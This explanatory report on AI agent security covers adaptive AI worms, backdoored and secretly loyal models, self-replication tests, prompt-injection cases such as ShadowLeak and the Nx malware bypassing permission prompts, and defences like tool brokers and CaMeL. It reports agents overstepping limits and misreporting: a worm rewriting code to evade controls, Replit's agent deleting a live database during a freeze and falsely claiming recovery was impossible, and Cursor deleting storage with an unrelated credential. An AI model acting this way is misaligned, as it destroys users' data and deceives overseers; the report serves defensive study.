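By the same formula, owners would have to clean more than two-thirds of infected agents in each round to end the outbreak. But the figure of five contacts is a guess, and in the formula, a cleaned agent is as vulnerable as before. If an owner turns on the sandbox while cleaning an agent, the worm can't reinfect it.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

Conventional worms attack flaws that their creators chose beforehand. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, worked this way, and fixing the flaw it exploited was enough to stop it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to look for weaknesses in each machine and write an attack tailored to them. The model is freely available and small enough to run on one GPU, the kind of chip that does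 most AI computing. When the worm takes over a machine with a GPU, it is meant to install the model there. Copies on weaker machines send their requests to that machine.

The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and household-type devices. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also read public security notices to attack flaws disclosed after the model's training ended, and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts.

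Only 44 per cent of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and most failures came from mistakes the model made in the attack code. The worm made up for this by trying again, but on average about ten of the 33 machines were never captured during the week. Five independent attempts would have captured a machine about 94 per cent of the time, so some machines were much harder to capture than others, and repetition alone wasn't enough.

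The network was an easy target, because every machine had at least one planted flaw and none ran software to detect or block attacks. In the main runs, the worm's model ran on the researchers' own GPUs. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers also gave it ready-made tools for copying itself, but no means of hiding, which a criminal would probably add.

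The experiment didn't test defences, so it can't show whether ordinary monitoring would have stopped the worm on the first day. But on several occasions the worm rewrote its own code to get around security controls on the machine it was using. The researchers had put their containment outside the virtual machines so that the worm couldn't alter it.

Guan and colleagues argue that patching one flaw blocks only one of the worm's many ways to spread. Page (2026), in *You can't patch your way out of it*, reports that some outside experts see no reason to panic. The two sides disagree partly about speed. The worm can enter a machine only if it finds a weakness, so patching still works, and so does segmentation, which divides a network into parts that can't freely reach one another. But WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of machines even though a patch for the flaw it used had been available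 for months. An outbreak can do serious damage long before these measures end it.

### A dormant order

A compromise could also reach many agents without a worm. Matsuoka asks what would happen if thousands of agents already contained the same hidden rule and one message activated it. He calls this scenario "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army of clones against its own generals. The scenario requires six conditions.

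| Condition | Example with coding agents |
|---|---|
| *I*: someone has planted a hidden rule | A popular skill tells agents to delete everything they can when two ordinary terms appear together |
| *D*: the rule survives | The skill stays installed for months |
| *T*: the trigger arrives | A routine email about a fault contains both terms |
| *A*: the agent has authority | It holds credentials for the company's code and cloud accounts |
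| *W*: valuable targets are within reach | Those credentials also cover the live database and the backups |
| *U*: containment and recovery fail | Rebuilt machines load the same skill and delete the data again |

The rule and trigger must also reach enough agents, and this can happen in three ways. An attacker can plant the rule in a model or skill before many people install it, then broadcast the trigger. Clean agents can instead pick up the rule later, for example from a shared memory, and receive the trigger afterwards. Or infected agents can pass the attack to one another, as in AgentWorm. In logical form, the disaster requires

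*I* and *D* and *T* and *A* and *W* and *U*, and [(release and broadcast) or (later planting and broadcast) or spread between agents].

If a defender reliably rules out any one of the six lettered conditions, the fleet-wide disaster can't happen, although some agents may still do local damage. For example, backups that no agent can reach won't prevent the first deletion, but they will keep it from becoming permanent.

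Matsuoka found laboratory or real-world evidence for the separate parts, but no public case of them all occurring together as of 5 August 2026. He warns against treating evidence for each part as evidence for the whole, since the parts come from different systems and may not fit together. It would be just as wrong to multiply six small probabilities as if they were independent and dismiss the result, since a company that gives its agents too much authority may well also leave its backups within their reach.

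One real attack came fairly close. In July 2025, an attacker used a token with excessive permissions to add an instruction to an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, telling the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. Amazon's own update channel distributed the release to users, but the instruction never ran because the attacker had made a syntax error.

### When two safe-looking groups infect each other

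Matsuoka uses a small calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, to show how a compromise can keep spreading even when each group of agents looks safe.

Suppose a company has networked agents, which exchange messages freely, and more isolated agents, which only use some of the files that the networked ones produce. Each infected networked agent infects on average *a* = 0.75 other networked agents and *b* = 0.40 isolated ones before anyone removes it. Each infected isolated agent infects on average *c* = 0.55 networked agents and *d* = 0.45 other isolated ones. An outbreak confined to either group would die out because *a* and *d* are both below 1.

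Now follow one infected networked agent. It infects 0.75 others, which infect 0.75² more, and so on. Including the first, the total within its group is

1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4.

These four infect 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents. Spread within the isolated group multiplies that number by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.82, giving about 2.91. They in turn infect 2.91 × 0.55 ≈ 1.6 networked agents. One networked infection has led to 1.6 new ones by way of the other group, so the outbreak grows. In general, when *a* and *d* are below 1, this happens if

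*bc* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*).

Here, 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.220, which is larger than 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375.

The growth factor per generation of infections is

*ρ* = ½[*a* + *d* + √((*a* − *d*)² + 4*bc*)] = ½(1.20 + √0.97) ≈ 1.092.

At that rate, the number of infected agents doubles about every eight generations. Matsuoka then supposes that the company isolates messages, quarantines imported files, locks the agents' settings and removes infections faster. He lowers the four numbers to 0.35, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. This reduces *bc* to 0.008, far below the threshold of 0.572, and the growth factor to 0.381. After about five generations, a hundred infections would shrink to fewer than one.

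A company could stop the outbreak in the first example just by checking the files that pass from networked to isolated agents. That could reduce *b* from 0.40 to 0.24, which would be enough, since 0.24 × 0.55 = 0.132. The calculation also assumes that plenty of uninfected agents always remain, so it describes the start of an outbreak and can't predict how large it will become.

### A backdoored coding agent

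Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack on a whole country's software in 2028. In their scenario, AI writes about 95 per cent of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese spies steal the credentials of engineers at a leading AI developer, study its data filters and fill public code repositories with poisoned material that will pass the filters. A coding agent trained on this material writes sound code for most users, but adds subtle flaws when it sees signs of American software, such as naming styles used by federal contractors.

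Banks, government agencies and defence contractors install the flawed code, and the spies use the flaws to take over financial, military and industrial systems. The developer discovers the backdoor nine months later. By then, nobody can tell which code is safe, and the country has to rewrite years of software.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Steal engineers' credentials | Common in real attacks |
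| Get poisoned text past the filters | Some test comments passed a public filtering process; no public demonstration against a leading developer |
| Make the agent recognise its target | Small models reacted to a company's name in a file path |
| Make it write varied, subtle flaws | Models did this after direct training, but not after reading poisoned public data |
| Keep the behaviour through later training | Some backdoors survived and others didn't |
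| Exploit the flaws across a country | Not shown |
| Leave defenders unable to separate good code from bad | Not shown |

The evidence for subtle flaws comes from the sleeper-agent experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, in which the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. An increase that large would be risky for a spy because somebody might notice, so the flaws in the scenario are rare enough to look like an ordinary coding agent's mistakes.

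That may hide them from one company but not from everyone. Suppose an ordinary agent adds a serious flaw in 10 of every 10,000 changes, and a backdoored agent does so in 12. A company that makes 10,000 changes couldn't tell the difference, because chance alone moves the count up or down by about three. Across 10 million changes, the expected counts are 10,000 and 12,000, and chance moves them by only about 100. An organisation that pooled reports from many companies could detect the backdoor, if people were finding the flaws.

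Sceptics have good reason to doubt that people would permanently lose control in this scenario. The developer can withdraw a hosted model everywhere at once, which immediately stops it from adding new flaws. Version histories show which code changed during the nine months, and companies could have a different model review it before deciding what to rewrite. Segmentation and new credentials would limit what the spies could do in the meantime. But these measures won't find every subtle flaw, and a bank can't switch off its payment system while it searches for them. The attack could do enormous damage, though permanent loss of control seems much less likely.

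### Malware that runs on captured computers

Malware that runs its own model on stolen computers doesn't depend on a criminal's server, which can go offline, or on an account that an AI company can close. Evidence that this is possible has grown quickly. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on RepliBench, a set of tasks such as obtaining computing power and copying model weights. They found no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the component tasks.

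In a test by Palisade Research in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other machines and set up a working AI model on them in 81 per cent of attempts. It installed an openly available model rather than a copy of itself, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. The test conditions made success easier. Live in the Future points out that the target machines ran software with known weaknesses and had suitable GPUs, and that the researchers told the model to replicate and let it run commands without human review.

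In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at whether a model could spread through cheap household devices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, they split one model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so writing a 500-token plan would take about 21 minutes.

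In another test, a small model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Completing the whole process of spreading was harder. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server and spread a much smaller model from machine to machine across a network of eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had left a way into every device open.

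The models that might fit on the devices couldn't manage the process, and the one that could was far too large. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," the researchers wrote, as quoted in Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Getting into devices that nobody has left open would still be a separate problem.

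Michael Bailey, who researches botnets (networks of devices hijacked by an attacker), doubts that this would be a new kind of threat. He helped study Mirai, a botnet that disrupted much of the internet in 2016. He told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Mirai already ran on many types of device, although people had to adapt it to each. He thinks AI would take over that work and make attacks cheaper, but that Anthropic hasn't yet demonstrated even this convincingly, because the break-in it tested was trivial.

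Defenders would also have time and visible clues. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* explains that such a worm cannot spread both quickly and stealthily, since each new copy requires transferring several gigabytes. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. If it doubled every three days and each copy needed 15 devices, one copy would need about 17 doublings, or around seven weeks, to fill two million devices, about the peak size of the recent Kimwolf botnet.

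In a company, staff could use those weeks to isolate infected machines, patch the rest and cancel stolen credentials. Home devices are more vulnerable, because few people monitor the network traffic from a TV box and many cheap models get no security updates. Internet providers could block some of the spread, but a few surviving copies might restart it. A worm like this could become a lasting nuisance without reaching important systems, or it could give an attacker a base that is very hard to remove.

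Real attackers have started to automate the earlier steps. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that Google found a system that looks for flaws in software updates, writes attacks and carries them out without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an AI agent that spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company while its operator occasionally sent messages such as "Go on". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement.

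The telecom attack also supports the sceptics. The agent got in through a flaw that Cisco had fixed in August, and went further using flaws from 2013 and 2020, so prompt patching might have kept it out. Neither attack involved a worm, and no AI-driven worm appears to have spread outside a laboratory. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks the biggest threat for now is people who use AI to improve their hacking, according to NDTV's syndicated story *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Devices*.

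### Leaders with secretly loyal AI

Patching and new passwords help only if the people in charge want to stop the attack. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider an attacker who is the person in charge. Someone who seizes power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can defeat the attempt. If AI systems do the work of those soldiers and officials, a leader may need far fewer people. In one scenario, the head of an AI company gives its models a secret loyalty, the models pass it on to their successors, and governments and armies then adopt these models.

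Planting a loyalty in a model is the step with the most evidence, but the small models that Lamerton and Roger trained only encouraged users who already held extreme views. A coup would require a model that pursues one person's interests across many situations and waits for the right time to act. No public experiment has produced such a model.

There is only weak evidence that loyalty could pass to later models. It comes from *Phantom Transfer*, in which a simple preference for a president spread between models. A complex plan, and the judgement to conceal it, would be much harder to pass on.

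Governments are adopting AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 per cent of US federal employees used it daily or several times a week, and report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. These figures measure use and spending, not how much authority AI systems have. An assistant that drafts memos, for example, has no authority over troops. A coup of this kind would need systems that can control weapons, communications or essential services without human consent.

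The usual case for containment is weakest in this scenario, because the leader may control the logs, updates and credentials, and can order staff not to investigate. Segmentation still helps if it divides authority as well as networks, so that courts, legislatures and separate military commands can each shut down the systems they depend on. Buying from several developers would also help, because a loyalty planted at one company wouldn't automatically reach the others' models. If a single company supplied every agency and its leader also controlled the off switch, people might discover the loyalty but be unable to act on it.

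## What protects a working AI system against malicious code?

A company often can't tell whether its agent contains a backdoor, a poisoned note or a malicious skill, but it can still limit what the agent can do. Those limits have to be enforced outside the model. If the only safeguard against deleting the database is a line in the agent's instructions, an attacker who controls the model's behaviour can make it ignore that line.

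The alternative is to treat every command the model writes as a request. A separate program, which Matsuoka calls a tool broker, compares each request with fixed lists of permitted operations, destinations and amounts, then carries it out or refuses it. An ordinary program can check whether an account may delete a file, and it returns the same result every time. It refuses a forbidden deletion whether the request results from an attack or a mistake.

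The broker is useless if there is a way around it. In August 2025, attackers put malware into packages of Nx, a set of tools for building software. Matsuoka describes how the malware looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q agents installed on the victim's computer and tried to start them with options that skip their permission prompts, so that they would help it find sensitive files. Nobody had tampered with the models. Any program that can start an agent with its permission prompts turned off can bypass them, so the prompts are a convenience for the user rather than a security boundary.

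### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) listed eight principles for designing such boundaries, and *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) still reprinted them for students of computer security. Four of them matter most for agents.

Least privilege means giving every program and user only the access the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or an attack. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder's reason is that users soon complain when they are mistakenly refused access, while access granted by mistake may go unnoticed. Complete mediation means checking every access, including during start-up, maintenance and recovery. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held separately, so that one deception or breach of trust isn't enough to gain access.

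To illustrate how a company might apply these principles, suppose it has an agent that reads email, edits code and holds cloud credentials.

| | Before | After | What an injected instruction could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Email** | Reads the whole mailbox and writes to anyone | Reads one folder of bug reports and drafts replies to listed colleagues | Put a false statement in a draft |
| **Code** | Changes every repository and publishes releases | Proposes changes to one repository, which a person must accept | Propose a subtle flaw that the reviewer misses |
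| **Cloud** | Holds a permanent administrator key | Gets a 15-minute token that can only read test logs | Read those logs |
| **Network** | Reaches any address | Reaches the code store and an internal copy of approved packages | Hide data in a proposed change |
| **Settings and memory** | Edits both freely | Can't edit settings; every note records its source | Leave a misleading note marked as untrusted |
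| **Backups** | Can delete them with the administrator key | Has no access | Nothing directly |

The restricted agent can still fix bugs, but an attacker who hijacks it can no longer destroy the company's data or publish malware under its name. The most serious remaining danger is a subtle flaw in the code the agent proposes. Proposing changes is its job, and permissions can't block the bad changes without also blocking the good ones. Zha and Wang's agent worm showed the same limit, getting past ordinary access controls because it used only permissions that the agents legitimately had.

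### The main controls

Pinning protects against poisoned packages. The company specifies the exact version of each package it uses and the hash of its contents, so a malicious new release isn't installed automatically. Signatures show who published a package, but they didn't help with Red Hat's infected versions because the signatures were genuine. Pinning would have kept those versions off machines that already used an older one. Pinning also blocks security fixes, so somebody has to review and install updates regularly.

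Matsuoka would pin everything else that shapes the agent's behaviour, including adapters, prompt templates, skills and tool descriptions. A tool's supplier can show a harmless description when the company approves the tool, then replace it with one containing instructions to read private files. If the company has recorded a hash of the original description, the broker can detect the change and block the tool until someone approves it again.

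A model file needs a safe format as well as a known hash. The security company JFrog found about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Loading one of them gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. A format that stores only numbers prevents this, provided the company using the model also stops its software from running code supplied with it. The format doesn't protect against a backdoor in the numbers themselves.

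Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. The intruder at Grafana Labs used a credential three days after the infection, by which time a one-hour token would have expired. But in the thefts Elastic studied, attackers logged in after an average of eight minutes, when a one-hour token would still have worked. Expiry is therefore most useful when combined with narrow permissions.

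Limits on outbound traffic stop malware from sending what it finds to an unfamiliar address, but they are weaker when an agent has a legitimate way to send messages. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandboxed agent that is allowed to send email can still leak secrets in a plausible message. An agent that runs on its provider's servers can also bypass the customer's network. In a 2025 demonstration called ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's research agent collect private data from a Gmail inbox and put it in a web request. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might not have seen it. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

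Matsuoka therefore recommends that no single agent have both free access to secrets and a free choice of where to send data. Even text that has been reviewed can leak small amounts of secret information. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained models to hide 32-bit secrets in ordinary prose, and the receiver recovered them with 87 per cent accuracy. At 32 bits per message, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take eight messages, plus some repetition to correct errors.

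Recording where each memory came from protects against poisoned notes. Zha and Wang propose a defence that can interrupt an attack at several points between the saved note and the harmful action. It locks the settings files and keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory. If the agent has to read untrusted material, the defence then restricts its high-risk actions. The defence blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated. A company also shouldn't let an agent act on a remembered approval, because an attacker could have planted a note saying the finance director had agreed to a payment. The broker should check the approval again when the agent tries to pay.

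Human approval requires a person to authorize an action before the agent can take it. The broker must show that person the real recipient, amount and full command, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary. People stop reading the requests if they have to approve every routine step, so companies should save approval for actions such as payments, releases, data exports and deletions.

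Backups are the last resort, but an agent's credentials often give access to them. Backups need a separate account, old versions that nobody can overwrite, and at least one offline copy. Matsuoka warns that an agent that can change how long the company keeps backups could destroy them indirectly by making them all expire at once.

### Separating instructions from data

These controls mostly limit the harm that an injected instruction can do. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to stop the instruction from taking effect. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two models.

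*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one defence with a request to send Julie a summary of the company's job applicants. A planning model sees only this request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the records, has another model summarise them and sends the result to Julie. The summarising model reads the records but has no tools. Suppose an applicant has hidden in their record an instruction to email everything to an outsider. The instruction may distort the summary, but the program has no step for emailing an outsider, and the summarising model can't add one.

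The software that runs the program, called an interpreter, also tracks where every value came from and applies security rules before each tool call. In an example from *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), injected text changes a recipient's address. The planned step is still to send a message, but the interpreter can block it because the address came from an untrusted source.

The disadvantage is that the planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any results. Matsuoka reports that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection, with its security guarantee in place.

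That guarantee covers one agent. Suppose one agent fetches the applicants' records, a second coordinates the work and a third sends messages, each with its own CaMeL. The coordinator puts the summary, with its hidden instruction, into its request to the third agent, whose planning model reads the whole request as trusted. In the experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the third agent sent Julie her summary and also emailed the data to the outsider. The researchers proved that any such team has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents are flexible enough to pass results to one another.

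One defense, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering it. The other carries data that never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. Tests of multi-CaMeL used 949 attacks on each of five models.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
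| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average attack success** | **12.9%** | **0.2%** | **0%** |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but the test used a fixed set of attacks, and testers who adapt their attacks have beaten every leading model they tried. Multi-CaMeL's result is more reassuring because it follows from the system's design and was also observed in the test.

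On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Stronger models seem to cope better with planning without seeing the data.

Some tasks can't be planned in advance. A shopping agent may discover at the checkout that it has to log in with a code from an email. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required such replanning, so they wrote 60 tasks that all did. Each task also included helpful instructions from third parties, such as an instruction on a web page to log in. The results with GPT-4o were much worse on these tasks than on AgentDojo.

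| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | Updates the agent's permissions as it works | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan but allows checked changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan at the start | 0% | 0% |

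CaMeL's perfect security score is weak evidence that it can protect a working agent, because the agent completed no tasks here. The filter failed because it couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Filters in general also do much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

The best compromise was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data. It completed 55 per cent of tasks, while 9 per cent of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues consider this kind of training more practical than the stricter designs. That is a fair challenge to enforcing everything outside the model, but a company can't give administrator credentials to an agent with that rate of successful attacks. It could still use such a model with restricted permissions, and could also have the agent consult a person whenever a task needs an unplanned step. The experiment didn't test such consultation,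 because Li and colleagues told their agents to finish without asking for confirmation.

Another approach is to plan for many possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. The planning model writes a program with about 40 branches for events such as a cookie notice or a failed click, and roughly half of the program never runs. The system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading unprotected agents.

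An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, so the agent clicked it and went to a malicious site. The plan included a click, but the agent clicked the wrong target. Rules about data are hard to apply here because a click at a given point on the screen could mean anything. Limiting which sites the agent can reach would help whichever branch it took.

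### Closing one path or all of them

A large company may have thousands of agents and too little time to install every control on all of them. Matsuoka uses his Order 66 scenario to work out which controls are enough. The disaster needs all six conditions: a planted rule (*I*), its survival (*D*), a trigger (*T*), authority (*A*), targets (*W*) and failed recovery (*U*). The attack must also reach many agents in one of three ways. An attacker can release the rule in a popular model or skill and broadcast the trigger, an attacker can plant the rule later and broadcast the trigger, or the attack can spread from agent to agent.

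A minimal cut set is a group of conditions that prevents the disaster when a defender removes all of them, with none to spare. There are eight:

- any one of *I*, *D*, *T*, *A*, *W* and *U* (six sets);
- broadcast and spread between agents;
- release, later planting and spread between agents.

A company that only scans the models and skills it installs blocks the "release" route, but an attacker can still plant the rule later through shared memory. If the company also checks everything that agents write to memory, a worm can still carry the rule from agent to agent, so the company has to block all three routes. A broker that denies agents the authority to delete shared data is enough on its own, because it removes *A*, which every route needs.

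In practice, some of the six single conditions are harder to remove than others. To remove *I*, *D* or *T*, a defender has to recognise malicious meaning in weights, notes or messages, and will sometimes fail. Ordinary software can enforce limits on authority, targets and backups, but only if the broker covers every agent and every route to the data.

Matsuoka applies the same reasoning to four kinds of system. These are worked examples, not experiments.

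| System | Protection | Routes to mass damage | Worst remaining outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model on one computer | No tools, credentials or network access | None | Misleading answers, or a user who passes on a secret |
| Isolated agent | Sandbox, locked settings, no contact with other agents, a saved copy of its files | None | Damage inside the sandbox, which the company can reverse |
| Network of agents with shared memory | Little: broad tools, shared credentials, no separate backups | All three | Mass deletion, then reinfection |
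| Hardened network of agents | Signed releases, checked memory and messages, least privilege, protected backups | None; controls block each route in at least two places | One agent misbehaves |

All four could contain the same backdoored model. The isolated agent resembles the sandboxed agents that AgentWorm couldn't permanently infect. A company might want more than the minimum, as in the hardened network, because brokers have bugs and a second barrier protects the company while it fixes them.

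### Recovering from a compromise

After an attack, replacing the model may seem like the obvious remedy. But a clean model will read the same poisoned notes, load the same malicious skill and use the same credentials that the attacker has copied. If the other agents still have the malicious rule, they can also pass it back. Matsuoka recommends recovering in this order:

1. **Remove the agents' power to act.** Cancel their credentials, block outbound traffic, stop automatic forwarding and synchronisation, make shared storage read-only and isolate affected machines. This works even before anyone has found the malicious rule.
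2. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the external logs and record the hashes of models, templates, settings, skills and memory stores.
3. **Rebuild everything that can hold a rule.** Reinstall skills and packages from pinned lists, restore settings from a protected copy, and reconstruct memory from entries with a known source. Restoring a whole memory database could bring the poison back.
4. **Keep out old copies.** Stop other agents and devices from synchronising their contaminated notes or settings with the rebuilt system.
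5. **Test before reconnecting.** Issue new credentials, check the broker's rules and run harmless test actions to confirm that it blocks what it should.
6. **Restore access gradually,** starting with the least dangerous permissions.

The first step depends on the malware. Miasma could erase a user's home directory if someone cancelled its decoy token, so it is safer to shut down infected machines before cancelling any tokens found on them. The later steps depend on records made before the attack. A company that never recorded where its agent's notes came from may have to delete all of them.

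### What official guidance requires

Government agencies have reached similar conclusions, though most of what they have published is advice. Six agencies from five countries wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, they warn against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and would ideally limit agents to low-risk tasks. They also suggest that companies consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process instead of assigning it to an agent. Under this advice, the email and cloud agent described earlier would be hard to justify with its original permissions, and still debatable after they were cut.

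Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, gives more specific advice. Its recommendations include least privilege, temporary credentials and secure defaults, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The NCSC adds that an agent isn't ready for use if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. For baseline requirements, the NCSC's text in New Business refers readers to EN 304 223, an AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI. Such a standard is generally binding only when a law or contract requires it.

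The NCSC published further advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. The advice recommends sandboxes and human oversight and, according to SC Magazine UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*, warns against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* adds that organisations should be able to trace each action to a particular system or user and shut an agent down quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* says that formal guidance will replace this advice.

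In its 2026 notice on agents, NIST asks companies and researchers for information but doesn't require any controls. NIST also publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on AI, which Matsuoka uses. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection among the top threats to AI applications, as Li and colleagues note. A ranking can help a company decide what to fix first, but the NCSC's advice and the ETSI standard are more useful to a company that wants a list of controls to check its agents against.

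## Which engineering mistakes cost people control, and when are they negligent?

Such controls also limit the damage from honest mistakes, and companies without them have lost data with no attacker involved. Most documented mistakes are of five kinds: a wrong objective, a change that nobody tested properly, more access than the job needs, an unsafe default, and an assumption that made sense only for older systems. One accident often combines several. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also traced recent incidents to misconfigured test environments, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

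### A reversed sign

Yampolskiy imagined a hacker who reverses one sign in a program meant to cure cancer. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a real case, which was an accident. The company's researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. People compared samples of its writing, and the training program turned their choices into a reward, *r*. It also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from natural language. If *D* measures the drift and *β* sets the size of the penalty, the model was supposed to maximise

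*r* − *βD*.

Then a reorganisation of the code reversed the sign of *r*. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also affected the sign of the penalty. In effect, the model ended up maximising

−*r* − *βD*,

which meant writing fluent text that people would hate. The raters had instructions to give very low marks to anything sexually explicit. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening, as the accompanying paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), adds.

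The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. OpenAI suggests that the raters should have had a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota factory workers can pull to stop the production line. Without one, raters could only give the obscene text low marks, which the reversed sign turned into rewards. A quick test before training, to check that a pleasant paragraph scored higher than an obscene one, would have caught the error.

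### An update with old instructions in it

Two months after an insider's edit made Grok talk about South Africa, the chatbot began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an accident. Its explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), is that an update to other code on 7 July 2025 brought back instructions it had stopped using. They told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and not be afraid of offending people. When a thread contained hate speech, Grok tended to echo it.

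xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, but the update had been live for 16 hours by the time the company disabled the chatbot. Staff had an off switch and used it late. To find the cause, they had to experiment with the instructions and watch how the replies changed.

The accident may not be the whole explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had also edited Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI did not include that instruction among the lines it blamed.

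Publishing and reviewing the model's instructions, as xAI had promised in May, would not necessarily catch lines that another program adds later. xAI needed to test the complete text that reached the model, using threads full of extremist posts, and to try the update on a small share of users first.

### More access than the job needs

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and repeated the order eleven times, according to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

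The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. This was false, and he recovered it himself. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but this is poor evidence of the cause, because a model generates explanations of its behaviour in the same way as any other text.

The freeze was only a request to the model. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app, so nothing else prevented the agent from changing the real records. Heise adds that this was a demonstration app, although Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit now connects the agent to a separate development database, which would have prevented the accident.

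A similar accident nine months later did more harm. PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, lost its live database, according to its founder (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job on a test system when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, looked for a credential that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the company's account with its hosting provider, Railway.

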